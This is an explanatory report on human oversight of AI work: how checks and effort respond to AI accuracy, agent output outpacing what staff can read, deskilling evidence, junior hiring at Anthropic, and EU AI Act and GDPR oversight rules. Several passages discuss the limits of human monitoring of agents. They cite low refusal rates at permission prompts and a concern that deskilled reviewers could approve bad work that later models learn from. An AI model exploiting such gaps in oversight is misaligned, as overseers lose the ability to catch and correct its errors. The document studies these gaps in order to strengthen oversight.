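The AI is equally unsure about handwritten and foreign receipts, so the confidence rule sends both to the person. But the person is worse than the AI at foreign receipts, so learning to defer sends only the handwritten ones.

The value of a person's check depends on whether they are right where the AI is wrong. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* gives an example in which people with two different learning histories are equally accurate without the AI (68%) but differ in how well they can cover its failures, so the best way to divide the work differs too. For the same reason, the most accurate AI isn't always the best partner. In simulations from *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), teams did better with a set of specialist AIs than with a standard AI, even though each specialist was less accurate by itself.

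A separate program can also decide which team member should act. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, trained such a "manager" on past successes and failures, and it did significantly better than the alternatives they tested. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* cites work with people by Hemmer and colleagues, in which letting the AI delegate cases improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew it was delegating.

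These methods need records of how well people handle each kind of case, which many organisations don't keep. The records also go out of date. A person who used to classify all 300 receipts may do worse when only 100 pages of bad handwriting are left, or better after some practice.

### When a better AI makes people try less

A rule for assigning work can fail if people respond to it by changing how hard they try. *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 paper on adaptive delegation, builds this response into the rule. A coordinator gives each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with a person reviewing its work. The person finds effort burdensome, and how much they make changes with the AI's accuracy. The paper looks for an equilibrium, a combination of assignments and effort that neither the coordinator nor the person would want to change.

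The value of a check is proportional to the AI's error rate, 1 − p, so people who weigh their own time will usually check less as the AI improves. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and the engineer, who used to catch half the errors, stops checking. Just as many errors get through as before. This may still be a good outcome, because the engineer saves ten minutes per trip, but not if the company was counting on both the better AI and the checks.

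The person who checks also may not bear the full loss from an error. Suppose a wrong booking loses the company 600 minutes, of which only 150 fall on the engineer. Checking then saves the engineer only 6 minutes per trip on average, so the engineer will skip a ten-minute check that the company would want. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar conflict in a mathematical model, but for a different reason. The firm pays to run the AI and the worker doesn't, so the firm still wants human effort on projects where the worker would already have stopped.

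*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines how this conflict changes when the AI has the final say. In the paper's model, an employer wants to pick a good project from several that look alike. An employee can find out what the projects are worth, and more effort makes this more likely. The AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost. Either the employee or the AI has the final say, and the other reports its findings.

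If the AI decides, the employee's effort matters only when the AI has found nothing. If the employee decides, effort also lets them choose the project they like best over the one that suits the employer. The employee works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

AI decides: marginal cost of effort = (1 − E)b

Employee decides: marginal cost of effort = (1 − βE)b

Here b is what the employee gains from their favourite project, and β is the fraction of b they would gain from the employer's favourite. Because β is at most 1, the employee works at least as hard when they have the final say as when they don't. For example, if b = 1, E = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the marginal cost of effort equals the effort itself, the employee has a 70% chance of finding out what the projects are worth if they decide, but only 40% if the AI does. Athey and colleagues compare the drop to falling "asleep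 at the wheel". The employer has to weigh the extra effort against the risk that an employee with the final say will choose a project that is worse for the company.

In both cases, effort falls as the AI gets better, and it can fall so fast that the employer ends up worse off. In the next table, the cost of effort is the same, the AI makes the final decision, and the employer and employee prefer the same project.

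| Chance that the AI finds the good project | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employee finds it | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Chance that at least one of them does | 100% | 81% | 75% | 81% | 100% |

An employer whose AI succeeds 25% of the time would be worse off improving it to 50%, and better off with no AI. A perfect AI is as good as the employee working at full effort, but an AI that succeeds only some of the time leaves the employer worse off. Athey and colleagues call an AI that an employer deliberately keeps less reliable than it could be "unreliable AI". They also describe "antagonistic AI", which recommends options the employee dislikes. For example, an assistant that kept suggesting 5 a.m. flights would give the engineer a reason to look for a better flight.

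These results hold only if the employee's effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. If it responds weakly, or if the employee's interests are far enough from the employer's, the employer always prefers the better AI. The paper has no data on how people respond. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) cites two studies in which people made less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to hand decisions over to the AI when they believed more strongly that it would be right. This effect was strongest for grammar tasks and weaker for travel and picture questions, where people already delegated more. Both findings support the assumption that people make less effort with a better AI, but they don't show that effort falls enough to make a worse AI preferable.

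The argument for using a worse AI is also weaker when the person's job is to catch errors rather than find the answer. In the trip example, the lost time is 6 minutes per trip with an AI that is right 99% of the time and no checking. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it would be 13 minutes per trip even if the engineer caught every error. Using a worse AI makes more sense where an alert person could do the whole job well alone, as in Athey and colleagues' example.

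### More output than anyone can read

All these calculations assume that people have time for every worthwhile check, but at the companies that use agents most, they often don't. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the agents that staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

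Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and they estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
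| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer could not read a week's output in a week, even without sleeping. Reading for 40 hours would cover about 9% of it. Much of the output, such as messages about steps that went well, probably doesn't need a reader. But checking a page takes longer than reading it.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly AI output of the median OpenAI employee in a legal role grew 13-fold, and the median researcher's grew more than 50-fold. If that researcher had read all of the output in November and spent the same amount of time reading in June, they would have read less than 2% of it.

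Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic was spent waiting for human input. The share of sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. A check can therefore take up more than the reviewer's time, because other agents may sit idle in the meantime. It is unclear how much this matters, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

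So far, quality has not obviously fallen, even though people lack time to read everything. In the study, which compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People also reverse only the errors they notice, and if nobody reads most of the code, some errors could remain for a long time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, as it appeared shortly before Anthropic was expected to go public.

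When attention is scarce, a check is worth doing only if the loss it prevents outweighs the time it takes, and if it prevents more loss per minute than the other checks the person could be doing. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an employee catches half the errors in three pieces of work.

| Work | Chance of an error | Saved by catching it (L − F) | Time to check | Average loss prevented | Prevented per minute of checking |
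|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a supplier | 2% | 6,000 | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Report for a client | 20% | 300 | 15 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Meeting notes | 30% | 40 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

If the employee had 40 minutes, all three checks would be worth doing. With only 20 minutes, they should check the payment, even though it is the least likely to contain an error. That check prevents an average loss of 60 minutes, while checking both the report and the notes would prevent 36.

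To rank the checks this way, the employee has to know how much harm each error would do before opening the work, and agents' requests for attention are a poor guide to that. One Anthropic engineer in the study, quoted by Hochstein, complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Employees have started building agents to sort other agents' requests, but this saves attention only if the sorting agent can tell serious requests from trivial ones, and someone still has to check that it can.

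## What happens to the skill of a person who hands work over?

A person who hands work over gets less practice at it, and may gradually become worse at noticing when the AI does it badly. Someone who hasn't compared fares for two years may no longer recognise a bad one.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate industrial plants and aircraft because they consider human operators unreliable, but still count on those operators to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An experienced operator who has only watched the plant for years may have become a beginner again. They also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

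The operator also has to work out what the fault is. Bainbridge argued that people quickly recall only the knowledge they use often, and that they gain that knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Following a computer's advice gives them no practice at thinking a problem through. The automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and later generations would not have that experience. Operators of the most successful automation might need the most training, because they hardly ever have to step in.

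Operators may sense that they are losing skill. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual control.

The argument applies to experts who lose a skill, which researchers call deskilling, and to newcomers who never gain it. Experiments give better evidence about newcomers, because researchers can teach people something new in an hour but can't easily make an expert go years without practice.

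### Do experts lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the video, leaving the doctor to decide what they are. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it.

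Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The Decoder reports that all 19 doctors were experienced.

Differences in the patients' age or sex don't seem to explain the fall, although both strongly affect how often doctors find adenomas. The odds of finding one (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 0.40 before the change and 0.29 after it, a ratio of about 0.73. Adjusting for age and sex lowered the ratio to 0.69, making the fall slightly larger.

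Other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors with a heavier workload may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they have used for years.

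The doctors may instead have kept the skill but used it less. Someone used to a program marking the screen may look less carefully when it is off, but might do as well as ever if they made the effort. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that AI may have a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour". A patient with a missed adenoma is no better off either way, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating can probably recover faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

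The evidence on colonoscopy is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal". The Polish results are a good reason to measure what doctors can do without AI, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the fall and even weaker evidence that the doctors lost skill.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

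Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade, so the pilots' good hand-flying is a partial exception to her argument. Their trouble with reasoning is more relevant to language models, which mostly take over mental work. Pilots who said their minds wandered more often when the automation was on also tended to do worse on the reasoning tasks. Following the flight mentally may preserve some of the skill, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the less able ones could also have been more easily distracted.

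Volz and Dorneich found in 2020 that people got worse at planning flights by hand after relying on automation to do it. Flight planning is almost entirely mental, so it is a closer match than colonoscopy to having an AI write the plan. But the task was much more narrowly defined than most of what people now give an AI agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Do newcomers learn the work they hand over?

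Newcomers can produce much better work with AI but learn less from it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. One group practised with only their books and notes, another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with a tutoring version of the same model. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it gave hints without giving away the answer.

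| | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who had used the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The tutoring version avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students with books, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have badly misjudged how much the students had learned.

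Besides the hints, accuracy may also help explain why the tutoring version was better. Its instructions contained the right answers, whereas the open chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but it would also make copying more tempting.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 adults who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

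The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper itself reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The group without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

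The largest gap was on debugging questions, in which participants had to find what was wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this gap to the errors that people without AI ran into and had to fix themselves. Four of the 26 people without AI never finished the second task, whereas everyone with AI did, but the group without AI seems to have learned more by struggling. A person who supervises an AI needs debugging more than almost any other programming skill.

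### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Not everyone in the AI group learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
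| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The participants who used AI to find errors were the slowest and learned the least.

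The two people at the top handed over as much of the coding as some of those near the bottom, but unlike them, they then questioned the AI until they understood its code. If this held in a larger group, it would mean that people can hand over execution and still learn, provided they spend some of the saved time understanding what the AI produced.

The patterns are weaker evidence than the overall comparison because participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or better prepared, and might have scored well anyway. Two people are also far too few to show that their method is best. An experiment that assigned people to each method would test whether the method itself affects scores.

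InfoQ (2026) quotes a different objection from the writer Tom Smykowski, who argued that the study measures how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That is a fair limit, but programmers learn new libraries throughout their careers. The study has more serious limits. Participants were paid a flat fee to finish quickly, had no later use for Trio, and took the quiz straight away, so the experiment doesn't show what either group remembered a month later.

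Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, though their study didn't test agents. Some participants spent several minutes writing a single question, rereading the task as they did so. An agent that needs only one instruction would remove even that effort.

Some people also use AI when a study forbids it. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to prevent this. Online studies without such checks may be comparing people who were given AI with a group in which some used it secretly, which would make the harm to learning look smaller than it is.

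### Longer and newer studies

Later work mostly supports the finding that good performance with AI doesn't guarantee learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled experiments and concludes that AI often improves the work people do with it, while their later unaided performance stays flat or falls. The results vary a lot with the AI's design. The paper also notes that experiments can measure learning but are small, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only how they use the skills they already have. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

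The longest study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) searched their practice records for a pattern suggesting AI use. For most users, a stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill. This was not the case for users who appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newer entrants who had reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to perform better when working without AI.

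The paper's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that a contest without AI admits mostly the second group. Talent could produce much the same pattern if strong programmers learn quickly regardless of which tools they use. The study also had to infer AI use from records because it couldn't observe it directly. Still, it covers years rather than an hour, and its findings are consistent with Shen and Tamkin's conclusion that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it.

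Better design can help people learn, at least in the short term. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found a larger immediate gain in learning from a purpose-built learning environment than from a plain AI assistant (effect size 0.56, 95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). The environment's advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34, and could be due to chance.

Beginners in colonoscopy may even benefit from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference. A plausible reason for the result is that a program that marks adenomas shows a beginner what to look for hundreds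 of times, while the beginner still has to handle the camera and judge each spot. A programmer who asks AI for finished code has much less left to do.

Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI was faster but shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One valued AI as a personal tutor. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, and asked only about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Seniors probably welcome having fewer questions to answer, but they also lose an easy way to discover what a junior has misunderstood.

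### What each arrangement leaves people practising

The three arrangements exercise different skills. No study has compared all three by assigning each person to one for months and then testing everyone without AI, so the comparison below combines separate studies with inference.

| Arrangement | Still practised | No longer practised | Evidence that skill suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, person decides | Judging options | Searching for options | Tested on experts in colonoscopy, but without random assignment |
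| Person plans, AI executes | Setting criteria and breaking the job into steps | Carrying out the steps | Tested on newcomers for about an hour; inferred for experts |
| AI plans or drafts, person fixes | Finding faults | Planning and producing the work | Tested for flight planning; the effect on fault-finding is inferred |

An engineer who always chooses from three suggested itineraries practises weighing price against arrival time, but not finding routes that weren't suggested, such as flying to Milan and then taking the train for an hour to Turin. The colonoscopy study fits this, because the AI took over part of the search and the doctors then found fewer adenomas when they searched alone. The idea that judgement stays sharp in the meantime is an inference, and someone who picks the top suggestion every time isn't practising judgement either.

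A person who plans the work should keep the ability to break a job into steps, but only if they do the planning themselves. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers, respondents said they broke problems down less, and read documentation less often, when they worked with AI. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a programmer nominally in charge of the plan may leave much of it to the AI. According to the paper, nobody knows how important the skill of breaking problems down is for directing an AI.

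When a person plans the work and AI carries it out, the effect on the person's execution skills depends on their experience. An expert already knows what goes wrong in practice and can use that knowledge for some time. A newcomer who plans without having done the work is in the same position as the participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who had the AI write everything. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. Some worried about losing technical depth or becoming less able to supervise AI, though the study also described people learning faster and taking on work outside their usual expertise.

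Fixing an AI's work may be good practice at finding faults if the work contains faults and the person learns which ones they missed. Both conditions get harder to meet as AI improves, because drafts contain fewer errors and the remaining ones often go unnoticed, so people can't learn from them. Fixing also depends on knowledge that people seem to gain by producing the work and struggling with their own mistakes. This arrangement may therefore rely most on experience gained elsewhere, though no experiment has run long enough to confirm this in people who only fix AI work.

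Mitchell and colleagues see the same danger in overseeing agents, and argue that long use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They add that the AI could get worse too, because developers train models partly on human feedback. If people who have lost their skill approve bad work, the next model could learn to produce more of it. Mitchell and colleagues raise this possibility in a position paper and did not measure the effect.

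### When a skill can safely lapse

People let skills lapse all the time and often benefit. Few accountants now add up columns in their heads, and their accounts are more accurate than when they did. They can use the time they once spent practising arithmetic for work that machines do less well. On this view, a decline in unaided skill is no more worrying than a calculator user being slow at long division.

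Shen and Tamkin accept a version of this for programming. They left code-writing out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct mistakes in syntax (the exact form of commands) with an AI or a web search. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need those skills to tell whether an AI's code is right.

People could safely let their mental arithmetic lapse because calculators are almost never wrong, nearly everyone has one within reach, and a rough estimate is enough to catch a mistyped number. Mathematicians can also safely leave proof checking to Lean, as long as they still understand the statement being proved.

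The comparison with arithmetic fails when finding the AI's errors requires the skill that has lapsed. In the trip example, checking saves 18.5 minutes when the engineer catches half the errors. If they catch only 30% because their knowledge of fares has faded, checking saves about 7 minutes, and if that rate keeps falling, checking eventually takes more time than it saves. They might then reasonably stop checking, and would lose the only practice they had left.

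It also fails when the AI may be unavailable at the moment someone needs the skill. The doctors in Poland worked without AI on some days, so the lower detection rate mattered for the patients they saw then, however good the program was. If the AI were always on and found more adenomas than unaided doctors ever had, patients could be better off even though the doctors had become worse. That isn't certain, because according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recent studies in ordinary practice have cast doubt on how much the AI improves detection.

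A skill can also be necessary for learning another. A student who never learns to solve equations will struggle with later mathematics, even if an AI could have solved every equation in the exam. The argument for letting skills lapse is therefore much weaker for newcomers than for experts, who can rely on what they already know, at least for a while.

Finally, a skill that one person can safely lose may not be safe for everyone to lose. An engineer who has forgotten how fares work can ask a colleague, unless the colleague has forgotten too. Most members of a profession can safely lose a skill if others know who still has it and how new people will learn it.

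### Fewer junior hires at Anthropic

Newcomers have traditionally learned by doing simple work under experienced colleagues, and AI now does much of that work. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of agents has grown. According to the figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

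These figures are shares, and the company has tripled in size in a year. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. Of every 100 employees Anthropic used to have, about 13 were junior technical staff (21% of 61). It now has about 300 employees for each of those 100, and about 24 of them are junior technical staff (14% of 168). The periods behind the figures don't match exactly, but Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than before. It is harder to tell whether it now hires fewer of them each month. Total technical hiring has grown, but it would have had to triple to keep the number of junior hires the same.

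There is decent evidence that AI is part of the cause. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an account of the study on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the number of junior staff grew more slowly in jobs that involved more complex use of Claude. Entry-level tasks tend to have clear rules and a clear endpoint, which makes them easy to give to an agent.

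As Hochstein reads the study, managers also now look less for people with expertise in a particular field and more for people with good judgement who can work independently. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark made a similar point in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now run them, so the company gets more out of each person's intuition.

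Other explanations are possible. A company growing this fast that can attract experienced people might have hired more of them anyway. Managers may also cite AI to justify a choice they made for other reasons. Bot Mutiny relays criticism from the Yale social scientist Julián Posada, who noted that no outside auditor had assessed the report. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, has found that job markets exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Frank was talking about the wider labour market, not Anthropic, and companies in that market were also reversing their pandemic hiring.

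Anthropic isn't a typical employer, but some others report something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Because these companies are all Anthropic's customers, they are a poor sample of the economy.

If the slowdown in junior hiring lasts, it will affect oversight as well as jobs. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. A single company can avoid the problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others. Anthropic has given its staff shares in the company, set up an early-warning system for jobs at risk and moved people into new roles, but it concedes in its own report that "none directly address the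 slowdown in junior hires".

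## What does the law require of the person in charge?

European Union law requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand, overrule and stop it. The law doesn't require them to catch any particular share of the system's errors. The main rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, also protects people from important decisions that no human has really made.

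Choosing among job applicants is a high-risk use of AI, unlike booking a trip to Turin. Suppose the engineer's company uses AI to help fill a job and names a recruiter to oversee it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. The first requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The purpose, set out in the second, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

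Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider (the company that develops the system) can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. The recruiter examples are added.

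| The overseer must be able to | For the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it misjudges foreign degrees, and notice when it does |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a ranked list is persuasive even when it is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 82 is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone the system ranked last |
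| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt an agent before it e-mails the rejections |

A provider could supply everything on this list and still leave the overseer unable to monitor the system in practice, because few people would have time to read a complete log. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. To answer that one question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take almost half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

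Article 14's wording on automation bias is also weak, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The article doesn't set a detection rate either. Testers at Anthropic's permission prompts refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, although they had the power to refuse all of them. A court could decide that "effectively" requires more than the power to refuse, but for now providers have nowhere to look up how much more.

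The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little if the same resemblance fools both. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, so the rule may not apply where a false match could do the most harm.

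### When the rules apply, and what guidance exists

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The recruiter's system therefore has the earlier date, and a program that marks tumours on scans would normally have the later one.

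The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Even so, the draft would close some loopholes. A company can't escape the high-risk rules by having a person make the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the work between linked agents wouldn't help either, because the law firm Arthur Cox says the Commission would assess them as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A provider that markets a general assistant as suitable for almost anything couldn't avoid the rules just by forbidding its use for recruitment in the terms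 of service.

The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives more practical guidance. It is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how those institutions handle personal data. The checklist items include written authority to override the system, the power to halt it without fear of reprisal, a maximum workload per shift, and no other duties during oversight work. For decisions with serious consequences, the checklist recommends that more than one person review the case independently.

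By this standard, a recruiter with 500 applications to review in one afternoon has no realistic chance to oversee anything. Four hours would allow about 29 seconds for each application.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples include automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

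Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "reject" after the AI has made its recommendation. The leading case on this is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score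 and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If the lender alone made a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to explain its decision but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

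The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The Court relied on the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people are protected without having to invoke it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

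The judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another. If the recruiter's own employer runs the AI, the more direct question is whether the recruiter's involvement is meaningful. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on European data protection law, treats a decision without meaningful human intervention as one based solely on automated processing. An earlier EDPS report similarly rejects as a myth the idea that human supervision means a decision isn't automated, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025).

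If the AI marks 100 applicants as unsuitable and the recruiter rejects 99 of them, this looks a lot like the lender's reliance on SCHUFA, though the recruiter might have agreed because the AI was right all 99 times. Rejecting only 85 would look more independent, but the 15 rescued applicants may be the wrong ones, since people often override correct AI advice. Neither article sets a minimum number of overrides, and a sensible one would be hard to choose. The recruiter's reasons for individual decisions would be better evidence of independent judgement, especially if they mention something that wasn't in the score.

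### What this means for the three arrangements

The recruiter could work with the AI in any of the three ways. The last column is an inference from Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment, because neither mentions these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can the recruiter oversee it? | Is the rejection a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI scores applicants and the recruiter decides | Nothing happens until the recruiter acts, but the scores may anchor their judgement | Yes, if the recruiter considers each applicant and doesn't just follow the score |
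| The recruiter writes the criteria and an agent screens applicants and sends rejections | The recruiter has a standard to check against, but must stop the agent before the e-mails go out | Probably not, because the recruiter chose the rule but considered no individual |
| The AI proposes the criteria and a shortlist, and the recruiter corrects them | The recruiter can change anything, but may not know why the AI chose it | Only if the recruiter also looks at the people left off the shortlist |

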